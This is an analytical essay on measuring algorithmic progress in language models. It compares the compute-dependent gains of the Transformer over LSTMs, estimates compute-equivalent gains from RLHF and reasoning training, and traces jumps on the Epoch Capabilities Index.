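Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters to a forecaster once compute budgets depart from their past trend. If growth in compute slows from 4.1-fold to 2-fold a year, a forecaster who treats algorithmic progress as a separate process will leave it at 1.63-fold and expect effective compute to grow 2 × 1.63 = 3.26-fold a year. If the algorithmic gain depends on compute, it grows only 2^0.35-fold, or about 1.27-fold, and effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. The first forecast would then be about twelve times too high after ten years. The gain would also stop growing if compute did.

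### The same models show 63 percent a year or none

In the example, every model in the series is a modern Transformer with the same mixture-of-experts design. If the analyst compares them with dense Transformers, which use all of their parameters for every token, the gain stays at a factor of 2 from the first year onward, so its growth rate is zero. The analyst has changed only the reference algorithm, not the models or their compute.

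Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. The 63 percent growth is measured against a method that nobody uses any more, and the zero growth is measured against current practice. Gundlach and colleagues point out that even if future exponential gains over a fixed old algorithm were certain, they would not guarantee any progress over today's models.

Forecasters usually need the comparison with current practice, because a typical forecast starts from what present-day Transformers can do and predicts what more compute will add. The scaling law for Transformers gives that prediction, and its steeper slope already includes their growing advantage over LSTMs. Multiplying the compute by a further factor of 1.63 each year for better algorithms therefore counts this advantage twice. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes describes the standard estimate as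 "milking ever more advantage" from the one-time switch to Transformers.

How much compute the Transformer saves depends on the scale of training, so an estimate of the saving should include the amount of compute used and the older method it is compared with. Most published yearly rates are reported without either.

Anson Ho, whose 2024 estimate is the main target of this argument, has largely accepted it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he writes that almost all existing estimates were misleading because they credited new algorithms with gains that came from better data or from scaling up a handful of older inventions. He adds that scale dependence does not explain why capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

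### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiment took three days on eight graphics processors that were several years old. The largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so a claim about 10^22 FLOP extends the line over about five orders of magnitude. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating". He also worries that scale dependence might itself depend on scale. Two lines that diverge between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP may not keep diverging at the same rate at larger scales.

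The total gain is sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25 percent in each direction, holding the curve at its measured value at 10^16 FLOP, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Letting the curve move freely widens the range to between 17 and 2.16 million, but much of the extra width comes from curves that no longer match the measured losses, so the narrower range is more reasonable. Even that range spans a factor of 74. The Transformer's share of the logarithmic gain is more stable, at between 63 and 78 percent over the narrower range if the other factors in the table stay as they are.

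Poor tuning of the LSTMs could have exaggerated the difference in exponents. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They tested some obvious alternatives, but LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one, and a standard precaution against memorising the training text also made the LSTM worse. They acknowledge that a more extensive search might find LSTMs that scale better, which would shrink the factor of 352.

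However, the experiment's short context window probably reduced the transformers' measured advantage. The models saw only 128 tokens at a time, about a paragraph, and transformers are especially good at using text from much further back.

The accounting is also incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total of 3,360 with the 22,000 of the earlier estimate and find a remaining gap of 6.5. They describe the 22,000 as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues give it for 2014 to 2023. At 2.83-fold a year, the eleven years from 2012 would produce about 93,000, and the gap would be 28. The size of the gap says little about the quality of the experiment, because Whitfill's criticism implies that the target could itself be far too high. It does allow a test of how much the conclusion depends on what was left out:

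| Assumption about the missing gains | Share from the Transformer and Chinchilla |
|---|---|
| None, as in the published total | 88% |
| Tokenisation adds a factor of 1.68 and data a factor of 3 | 74% |
| Small innovations fill the whole gap to 22,000 | 72% |
| Small innovations fill the whole gap to 93,000 | 63% |

Even under the least favourable of these assumptions, two innovations account for well over half of the gain. An error in the factor of 352 could change this conclusion much more easily than the omission of many small improvements.

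### Why an earlier estimate for the Transformer is fifty times smaller

Ho and colleagues estimated a far lower gain for the Transformer. They added a term to their statistical model that lets Transformers have a lower loss than other networks with the same parameter count, amount of text and date. The removable loss was 4.6 percent lower, which they converted into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, this is about 20 percent of the total gain they estimate, with a range of 12 to 38 percent across the interval. It equals nearly two years of ordinary progress.

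The disagreement comes mainly from the form of the equation. The added term lowers every Transformer's loss by the same percentage, whatever its size, and does not change the exponents. The estimated gain therefore barely changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. The equation cannot represent a steeper scaling law for Transformers, if they have one. Because the later Transformers in the data are also larger, the time term can absorb much of any advantage that grows with scale. Some of the estimated general progress after 2017 may therefore be due to the Transformer.

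The comparisons differ in other ways too. The statistical model compares Transformers with every other architecture in the data, including improved recurrent networks from later years, whereas the experiment uses a plain LSTM that would have been available in 2012. Published models also vary in how well their developers tuned them. The two estimates agree quite well at very small scales, with factors of about 7 and 7.9, and diverge only where the experiment relies on extrapolation. Ho and colleagues warned that their long-run total does not account for scale dependence, and noted that LSTMs can be more efficient for small models.

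Gundlach and colleagues present their figures as closer to the earlier work than they are. They write that the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues attributes a 60-fold gain to the Transformer, which would be close to the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2017. But Ho and colleagues mention that number only as an example from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. The example concerns a single translation test and includes the effect of anything else that improved in those three years.

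An independent attempt to separate compute-dependent innovations from those that work at any scale also supports a large role for the Transformer. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes how his team at the University of Chicago tested several improvements on a reduced, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three innovations that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. For the Transformer, the team relied on published results and estimated a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent advances may account for about 99 percent of the cumulative gain. This is weaker evidence than a measured difference in slope, because the team sorted innovations into the two groups partly by reading the literature, without testing each one at several scales.

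There may also be more than two scale-dependent innovations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts is too low. It cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both cases the gain grows with compute. With a factor of 7 in the calculation above, three innovations would supply about 97 percent of the accounted gain, so the gain would be even more concentrated, though in three innovations instead of two. The growth rate against dense Transformers would also no longer be zero, because that result depends on the gain staying at 2.

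### The view from inside a laboratory

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds many "compute multipliers", changes that give the same performance for less money. He wrote that these frequently multiply efficiency by about 1.2, sometimes by about 2, and occasionally by about 10. He guessed that their combined effect had reached about a factor of 4 a year.

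About eight small multipliers, or two medium ones, would be enough for a factor of 4 in a year. A company with hundreds of researchers could plausibly find that many every year, which would make the yearly total fairly regular. But a few large innovations could still account for most of the gain. Five years at this rate give a factor of about 1,000, and on a logarithmic scale one tenfold multiplier would supply a third of that and two would supply two-thirds. The share from large innovations therefore depends on how often they occur, which Amodei describes only as "every once in a while." He also treats the move to reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning separately, as a shift in what developers are scaling up, so his multipliers don't include the largest recent change.

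Amodei had access to information that outsiders lack. But he published no list of the multipliers and no measurements, and he wrote the essay to argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap models were on the expected trend and that export controls on chips were still necessary.

Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, finds the total gain implied by Amodei's view implausible. A factor of 4 a year for seven years comes to about 16,000, and he thinks the total would be at least 3,000 even if progress was slower at first. That gain would have to come in addition to the Transformer, which the industry was already using. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the correct choice of its settings, amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year.

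He attributes the difference to double counting. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of the theoretical capacity of its chips. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60. The engineers have made a real 1.5-fold improvement, but the company is only using its chips as well as it did before it bought more, so the growth in compute already includes that improvement. A forecaster who multiplies that growth by 1.5 counts the improvement twice. The same can happen when a new chip supports faster, less precise arithmetic and engineers adapt the training process to it.

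Byrnes adds that this kind of optimisation has a limit, because no one can use more than 100 percent of a chip. It can give a large one-off saving over a careless first version, but it cannot keep giving a factor of 10 every two years.

The ablations also suggest that gains measured separately may not multiply. This is less of a problem for a company that tests each change on top of those it has already adopted, because it measures the combined effect as it goes. It is not public whether Amodei's multipliers come from such tests. Byrnes's figure is also uncertain because it leaves out the innovations that made it practical for models to handle long texts, which he considers very important but cannot quantify. An experiment with 128-token passages cannot measure them either.

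### What has become cheaper since GPT-2

One well-documented case covers only the years after the Transformer. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released a small open project called nanochat that reproduces the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, by his estimate, and training nanochat to the same level cost $73. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, a halving time of about nine months. Byrnes proposes the following breakdown:

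| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software optimised for the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Only the total factor of 600 was observed. Byrnes chose the individual factors to check whether his general account could fit it, and others could choose differently. Still, the case is good evidence for gradual progress. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of the saving comes from the switch to Transformers, the largest contributor in the experimental accounting. Excluding hardware improvements, the saving is a factor of 100, or a little over 1.9 per year, and it seems to come from a large number of unremarkable improvements.

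In Byrnes's breakdown, data contributes the most. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on carefully filtered educational text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this pattern is general. In his experience, few purely algorithmic changes have had a massive effect, and better data has a far larger effect than most of them. His main exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which he says also depends heavily on the data.

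The LSTM experiments cannot test this, because they kept the training text fixed and measured loss on the same kind of text. A better dataset mostly helps a model with the tasks people care about, and may barely affect that loss. The 88 percent is therefore a share of the gain from changes to the model and its training, as measured by loss. If better data also greatly improved performance on practical tasks, the Transformer's share of progress on those tasks would be smaller.

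A small experiment from September 2026 compared data and model design directly. The experimenters trained models with combinations of successive public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of compute, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, or about 1.5-fold a year, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain, or about 1.24-fold a year.

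Each recipe bundles many small changes, so the result is consistent with gradual improvement. Progress was still uneven. One newer text collection did much worse on these tests than the one before it, and one newer recipe did slightly worse at the largest scale. As in the ablations, the separate gains did not multiply when combined. Moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest of both gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or roughly 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give about 44-fold.

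The gains from data might be smaller for large models. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough compute. The 2026 experiment could also understate the gains from model design, because many recent changes mainly keep very large training runs stable, and a run of 10^19 FLOP doesn't need them. In that small-scale experiment, better data and recipes together supplied about 40 percent of a threefold yearly rate, measured logarithmically. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen somewhat faster. Anyone defending the threefold rate has to attribute the rest to gains that appear only at large scale, unpublished work inside companies, or post-training.

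## Can instruction tuning, RLHF and reasoning training be counted as saved compute?

Post-training is harder to express as saved compute than the changes considered so far. The LSTM and Transformer experiments measured loss on ordinary text, but developers use post-training to make answers more useful, and its effects appear mainly in benchmark scores and people's judgements.

### From a score to an amount of compute

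To calculate a compute-equivalent gain from such scores, an analyst fits a curve of score against training compute for several models without the innovation. The model with the innovation scores higher than the curve predicts for its compute. The analyst finds the compute at which the curve reaches that score and divides it by the model's actual training compute.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so a common choice of curve is a sigmoid, which is S-shaped and flattens at both ends:

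ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀ C

Here p is the share of questions answered correctly, C is training compute, and a and b are constants to be fitted. The left side is called the log-odds. It is 0 at 50 percent accuracy and about 1 at 73 percent. If an innovation raises the log-odds by Δ without any extra training compute, then:

gain = 10^(Δ/b)

Suppose reasoning training raises accuracy from 50 to 73 percent, which raises the log-odds by 1, so Δ is 1. If ten times the compute would have raised the log-odds by the same amount, then b is 1 and the gain is 10. If the old curve is half as steep, the gain is 100, and if it is a tenth as steep, the gain is ten billion. Accuracy improves by the same amount in all three cases, so a large gain can mean either that the innovation helped a great deal or that extra compute would hardly have helped.

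In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to estimate such gains for a range of post-training methods. They used only published results, so they usually calculated a minimum gain instead of fitting a curve. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, did better than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is at least 20-fold. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had access to a translation program.

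Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The additional training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training compute, but some methods made each answer much more expensive:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of test, none on translation | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | about 10 times |
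| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a second model | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 200 times |
| Training on explanations written by a larger model | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | unchanged |
| Instruction tuning with RLHF (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 for human preferences, over 130 on three benchmarks, none on many others | unchanged |

A minimum gain based on two real models is more reliable than an estimate extrapolated beyond the largest model. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On a hard mathematics benchmark, Minerva with 8 billion parameters did better than the ordinary PaLM with 540 billion, so the gain was at least 67. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1,700 by assuming that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The estimate rose to 1.2 million with majority voting, in which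 the model solves a problem many times and submits its most common answer. The same combination had a gain of only 6 on an easier mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates "implausibly high" and suggest that scores do not actually follow a straight line.

Their minimum estimates can also be too high. The largest PaLM had seen too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less valuable than it would have been in a well-designed training run. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was smaller when they recalculated it using data from newer models. Researchers who invent a method may also choose benchmarks that show it at its best.

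A compute-equivalent gain is also not exactly the same as saved compute. It compares the improved model with a larger unimproved one. To find the saving, an analyst would instead shrink the improved model until it performed as well as the original. If the innovation helps large models more than small ones, shrinking the model reduces the benefit, so the saving is smaller than the gain.

### A tenfold gain from reasoning training

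In an August 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg used the curve-fitting method to estimate the gain from reasoning training. They fitted a sigmoid to OpenAI's GPT models and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training to match o1, a reasoning model probably built on it, on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The reasoning training had most likely added less than 20 percent to the training compute.

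Epoch AI repeated the calculation with two sets of mathematics problems and other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100, with a central estimate of around 10. If efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold gain would take about two years. Epoch AI considered this gain plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That fits the statistical estimate of about 7 for the Transformer, but not the factor of 77 or more that the later MIT experiments suggest at large scale.

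The estimate depends on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. Ho and Berg also compared OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4o, but o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training because Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of the earlier model. For the Chinese company DeepSeek, even a known pair would be difficult to interpret. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model, learned partly from an early version of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, so the "before" model already contains some of the innovation.

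Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. The GPT models differ in age as well as compute, and the newer ones benefited from better pre-training methods. In the fitted curve, that improvement is counted as an effect of compute. This makes the curve too steep, so it reaches o1's score with less compute and the estimated gain is smaller.

When a gain is very large, the training run it is compared to may be impossible. Under Chinchilla scaling, the amount of text should grow with the square root of compute, so a tenfold increase in compute requires about three times as much text, and a 10,000-fold increase requires 100 times as much. Epoch AI points out that there is not enough text for a training run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025, so a very large equivalent run could be "a purely fictional hypothetical". Developers could generate artificial text, but this would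 probably change the scaling curve. This problem affects the central estimate of 10 much less than the figure of 1.2 million for Minerva.

The gain also differs between tasks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a set of competition-style mathematics problems as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on all the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of these benchmarks, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken, and barely any on a test of creative writing. On most of the others, scores rose by more than 5 percentage points.

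One likely reason is that a program can check a mathematical answer but not the quality of a story, so mathematics gives a much clearer training signal. Benchmarks also tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, so the share of everyday tasks on which reasoning training made no difference may have been higher than 10 percent.

### Gains that cost compute on every answer

Reasoning models do better partly because they write much more before answering. Ho and Berg separated this effect from the effect of training by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without extended thinking. They attributed its improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet when extended thinking was off to training, and the further improvement when it was on to the longer reasoning. The two contributions were roughly equal. If a tenfold gain is split evenly, each contributes a factor of about 3.2, because the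 factors multiply.

This split gives training too much credit. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking increased the number by a further 10 to 20 times. An analysis of the same data in October 2025 corrected for this by comparing the two models at equal answer lengths. It fitted a line to Claude 3.7's scores at different lengths and measured how far Claude 3.5 fell below it:

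| Benchmark | Improvement at equal length | Further improvement from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares do not show that Claude 3.5 could have achieved most of the improvement by writing longer answers. The comparison includes no version of Claude 3.5 with answers thirty times as long, and such a model might have rambled or repeated its mistakes. Reasoning training taught the newer model to use the extra length. When two changes work mainly in combination, the share credited to each depends on which one the analyst counts first.

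Still, longer answers are a different kind of gain from a saving in training. A developer pays for training once but pays for a long answer every time somebody asks a question. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose reasoning training is worth ten times the training compute and makes answers 15 times as long. The alternative is a larger model with ten times the training compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, it has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token costs about 3.2 times as much to produce. Let training the original model cost 1 unit of compute, and let x be what that model would use to answer all its users' questions. The totals are then approximately:

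reasoning model: 1 + 15x

larger model: 10 + 3.2x

The reasoning model uses less total compute only if x is below about 0.76. For a developer that would have spent as much compute on answers as on training, x is 1. The reasoning model then uses 16 units and the larger model 13.2, so despite the tenfold saving in training compute, the reasoning model uses about 20 percent more compute in total.

Whether this matters depends on what someone wants to forecast. The first demonstration of a new ability may take only a few answers, in which case x is close to zero and the training gain is the relevant figure. The compute needed for each answer matters much more when forecasting how many people will use the ability. Davidson and colleagues draw the same distinction and report an extreme case. DeepMind's AlphaCode solved programming problems by generating many candidate programs and selecting a few.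 A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidates per problem did better than a version that took 100 times as much compute to train but generated only a thousand. The training gain was over 100, but each problem required 1,000 times as many candidates.

### RLHF and the choice of measure

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, their post-trained version of GPT-3, to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. The result therefore implies that post-training improved answers at least as much as a 130-fold increase in training compute.

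In their survey, Davidson and colleagues reached the figure of 3,900 by multiplying two estimates. Training on demonstrations improved people's ratings by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and RLHF then added more than a 130-fold increase would have. By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter model is equivalent to a GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, nearly 30 times the size of the largest one OpenAI had trained. Davidson and colleagues consider the measure too optimistic because RLHF trains a model to produce exactly the kind of answer that people prefer.

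The large number also reflects how little a bigger GPT-3 helped, which means that b in the formula above was very small. In the same comparison, adding a few lines to GPT-3's prompt, which requires no training, improved its ratings more than a 130-fold increase in size did. It is more plausible that extra size was a poor way to make GPT-3 follow instructions than that the prompt was equivalent to an enormous amount of learning.

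InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 shrinks when GPT-3 is given a better prompt. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons, but in only 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. Ouyang and colleagues also observed that GPT-3 could already do tasks such as summarising computer code, but needed more careful prompting. Some of the benefit of post-training therefore comes from making the model's existing abilities easier to use.

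The value of instruction tuning also depends on the measure. Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on FLAN, the collection of public datasets that Wei and colleagues had used to introduce the method. On requests from OpenAI's customers, people preferred this model to a baseline trained on human demonstrations about 30 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for InstructGPT. Instruction tuning helps models with unfamiliar tasks from public datasets, but those tasks differ from what customers wanted. Nearly half of the customers' requests were for generated text, such as a story, and under 4 percent were for classification.

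InstructGPT's results on public benchmarks were mixed. The smallest version did better than the largest GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness and two tests of summarising. On many other benchmarks, RLHF did not improve performance. At first, it also made the model worse at some tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English, which corresponds to a gain below 1. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing pre-training text into the RLHF stage.

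A year later, OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average score was 73.7 percent before and 74.0 percent after. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Chemistry rose by 13 points, while microeconomics fell by 13. Based on the average score, the compute-equivalent gain was close to 1.

This test removed most of the advantage that RLHF was designed to provide, because the prompts contained worked examples with explanations that showed the model without RLHF what kind of answer to give. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays, where it expected instruction-following to affect the result. The exam scores are therefore good evidence that RLHF added little knowledge or problem-solving ability to GPT-4, but they don't measure how much easier the model became to use.

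These results are from 2022 and 2023 and cover only one kind of post-training, RLHF. The later gains from o1 show that reinforcement learning can raise scores on difficult science questions when it rewards correct answers instead of answers that people like. For RLHF, a gain of 1 on exams and a gain of 3,900 in ordinary use are both defensible, but an average of the two would not describe either setting. This is good evidence for the milder form of incommensurability, that the gain differs too much between tasks for a single number to be useful.

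### When more compute would never be enough

The stronger form of incommensurability applies to tasks that the old method cannot do at any scale. Davidson and colleagues encountered this with agents, programs that let a language model take a series of actions, such as running code or searching the web. One agent in their survey could plan a chemical synthesis and send instructions to laboratory equipment. A language model with no connection to the equipment cannot do this, however long it is trained. They gave no compute-equivalent gain for several such systems and suggested comparing agent designs instead. That comparison would measure improvements to agents, but not the value of inventing them.

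In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes also counts tools and the ability to handle images or sound among the changes that "efficiency" does not really capture. This category is too broad if it means that none of these changes can be converted into saved compute. No amount of compute lets a text-only model look at a photograph, but GPT-4o could already answer some of the science questions on which o1 did better, so an estimate of 9 for that improvement is uncertain but still meaningful. Byrnes's narrower point, that these changes are important but the published yearly rates don't measure them, is easier to defend, at least for rates based on pre-training.

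Sometimes the equivalent compute exists in theory but is too large to be useful. Hernandez and Brown use brute-force search, which tries every possible solution, to explain why the first appearance of a capability may involve the largest gains. Consider a problem with n yes-or-no choices. Brute force may have to try 2^n combinations, while a clever method might need only about n² steps. The clever method is then about 2,600 times faster with 20 choices and about 10^26 times faster with 100. Neither number describes the invention in general, because the gain depends on the size of the problem, and nobody could carry out the brute-force search for 100 choices.

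For such cases, they advise looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead of a single factor. OpenAI's summary of the work describes early breakthroughs as possibly reducing the resources required "from totally infeasible to merely high". In practice, an infeasible amount of compute is much the same as an infinite amount, because a developer could not have obtained the capability in either case.

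A new kind of AI could create the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Forecasters have discussed a hypothetical case in which each doubling of compute improves a system as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. A tenfold increase in compute, which is a little over three doublings, would then equal an increase of ten orders of magnitude by the present measure. That is more than nine years of progress if effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, even though efficiency measured within the new approach might hardly have changed.

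Strictly speaking, effective compute has grown by ten orders of magnitude in this example, because the old method would need that much more compute to match the new one. A forecaster could calculate that figure once the new approach had appeared and someone had measured its scaling, but could not have predicted it from the old approach's yearly rate of improvement.

### Gains on different tasks do not multiply

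Even when every gain has a finite value, multiplying gains from different years can be a mistake. A critic of the usual framing compares the problem to a farm that produces ten times as many apples in one year, ten times as many oranges in the next, and ten times as many pears in the year after that. It has not increased its production of fruit 1,000-fold. If the farm began with 100 crates of each, the totals would be:

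| | Apples | Oranges | Pears | Total | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | – |
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 | 4.0 |
| Year 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,100 | 1.75 |
| Year 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.43 |

Total production has grown tenfold. The growth rate falls every year, although each year brings an equally large improvement in one crop.

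Post-training could produce the same error. RLHF had a more than 130-fold gain on human preferences but a factor of about 1, or essentially no gain, on exams. Reasoning training had a gain of about 10-fold on science questions and almost none on creative writing. Multiplying the two large gains gives 1,300, but no one has measured a gain of that size from the combination on any task.

Gains from some innovations multiply. A modern reasoning model is still a Transformer, so on a mathematics problem it benefits from both the Transformer's efficiency and reasoning training. Two gains can multiply only if the later model still uses the earlier innovation and the task benefits from both. Older gains can also lose value. If developers start teaching most important skills directly through reinforcement learning, a method that improves next-word prediction may matter less than it did when pre-training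 supplied nearly all of a model's abilities.

Even on a single task, multiplying the gains from separate methods probably overstates their combined gain. Five methods with a gain of 20 each would multiply to 3.2 million. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining methods, partly because such products become implausible so quickly, but they found few studies that tested methods both separately and together. They calculated that six techniques used together in AlphaCode produced a gain of only about 6. The ablation experiments showed the same pattern.

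### One number for many tasks

A defender of the yearly rate can accept that the gain differs between tasks and use an average. A broad index combines scores on many benchmarks, and a forecaster can fit a curve relating the index to training compute. If a post-training method raises the index, the curve gives a finite amount of extra training compute that would raise it equally, even if the method doesn't help with some tasks. MIRI's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year includes post-training in roughly this way, without assigning a separate value to each method.

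Such an average is usable, but it depends on which tasks go into the index. Suppose that ten times the compute adds the same number of points on every task, and that reasoning training improves mathematics and programming as much as 100 times the compute would but leaves everything else unchanged. If those subjects make up half of the index, the overall gain is equivalent to 10 times the compute. If they make up 90 percent, it is 63 times, and if they make up 10 percent, it is 1.6 times. None of these values is the gain on any individual task. An index that consists mostly of checkable questions will give a high estimate, which is suitable for forecasting scores on similar questions but not progress in fiction or conversation.

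An index can include a few tasks that the old method cannot do and still give a finite compute equivalent, as long as the old method could reach the new model's overall score. For example, if a tenth of the index requires a model to look at pictures, a text-only model can score at most 90 out of 100. A model that accepts images and scores 80 has a finite equivalent, because a text-only model with enough compute could reach 80 by doing better on the other tasks. But no amount of compute would let a text-only model match a score of 92.

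For reasoning training, a tenfold gain is a reasonable rough value for forecasting benchmark scores over a short period, if the forecaster also accounts for the extra compute that longer answers use. Over many years, the fruit problem can return within the index itself, because its maintainers replace benchmarks that have become too easy. An analyst who multiplies the gains estimated from each version may be combining progress on quite different tasks under the same index name.

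## Did the breakthroughs show up as jumps or bends in measured capability?

Benchmark scores reflect everything that improved a system, so using them avoids some of the difficulties of converting innovations into saved compute. On a plot of the best score against time, an innovation can cause a jump, where the line moves up at once and then continues at its old slope, or a bend, where the slope changes. It can also leave no visible mark.

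Suppose the best score has been rising by 6 points a year and a forecaster extends that line. A 5-point jump makes every later forecast 5 points too low, so the forecaster expects each new level ten months too late. Restarting the line from the new level fixes this. A bend from 6 to 14 points a year is worse because the error grows, from 8 points after one year to 24 after three. The forecaster also needs scores from several new models to measure the new slope. The forecaster can ignore an innovation that causes neither a jump nor a bend.

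### The record on the Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table uses data that Epoch AI retrieved on 1 September 2026. The last column shows how fast the score changed since the row above.

| Date | Record holder | Score | Points per year |
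|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 11 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 29 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 23 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 11 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 15 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, released on the same day as o1-mini, scored 135.8. The record rose 12.7 points between June and December 2024, and the next 12.4 points took almost a year. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen about 7 points between June and December, so the excess was nearly 6 points, or about five months of progress. At 15 points a year, the excess was a little over four months of progress.

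The length of o1's lead also suggests a jump. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, o1 led for just over three months, longer than any model except GPT-4, while the median lead was about seven weeks. Competitors took longer than usual to catch up with o1, as one would expect after an unusually large step.

Epoch AI also fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning record rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning record by 6. On the day of o1-preview's release, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals four months of progress at the reasoning rate or about nine months at the non-reasoning rate. The nine-month figure is close to the roughly eleven months that o1's tenfold compute-equivalent gain would suggest if effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

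The other innovations are harder to find in the index. Attention and the Transformer came too early to be included. RLHF should fall within an extended version that starts in December 2021, but InstructGPT did not set a record there. It scored 104.6, below the 109.0 of Google's GLaM from a few weeks before, which is consistent with the finding that RLHF made answers more useful without raising exam scores. The largest step in the extended version came in March 2022, when GPT-3.5 beat the previous record by 8.7 points. That improvement may not be real, because GPT-3.5's 90 percent interval runs from 104 to 122 and the previous record holder's from 94 to 127.

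### When did the slope change?

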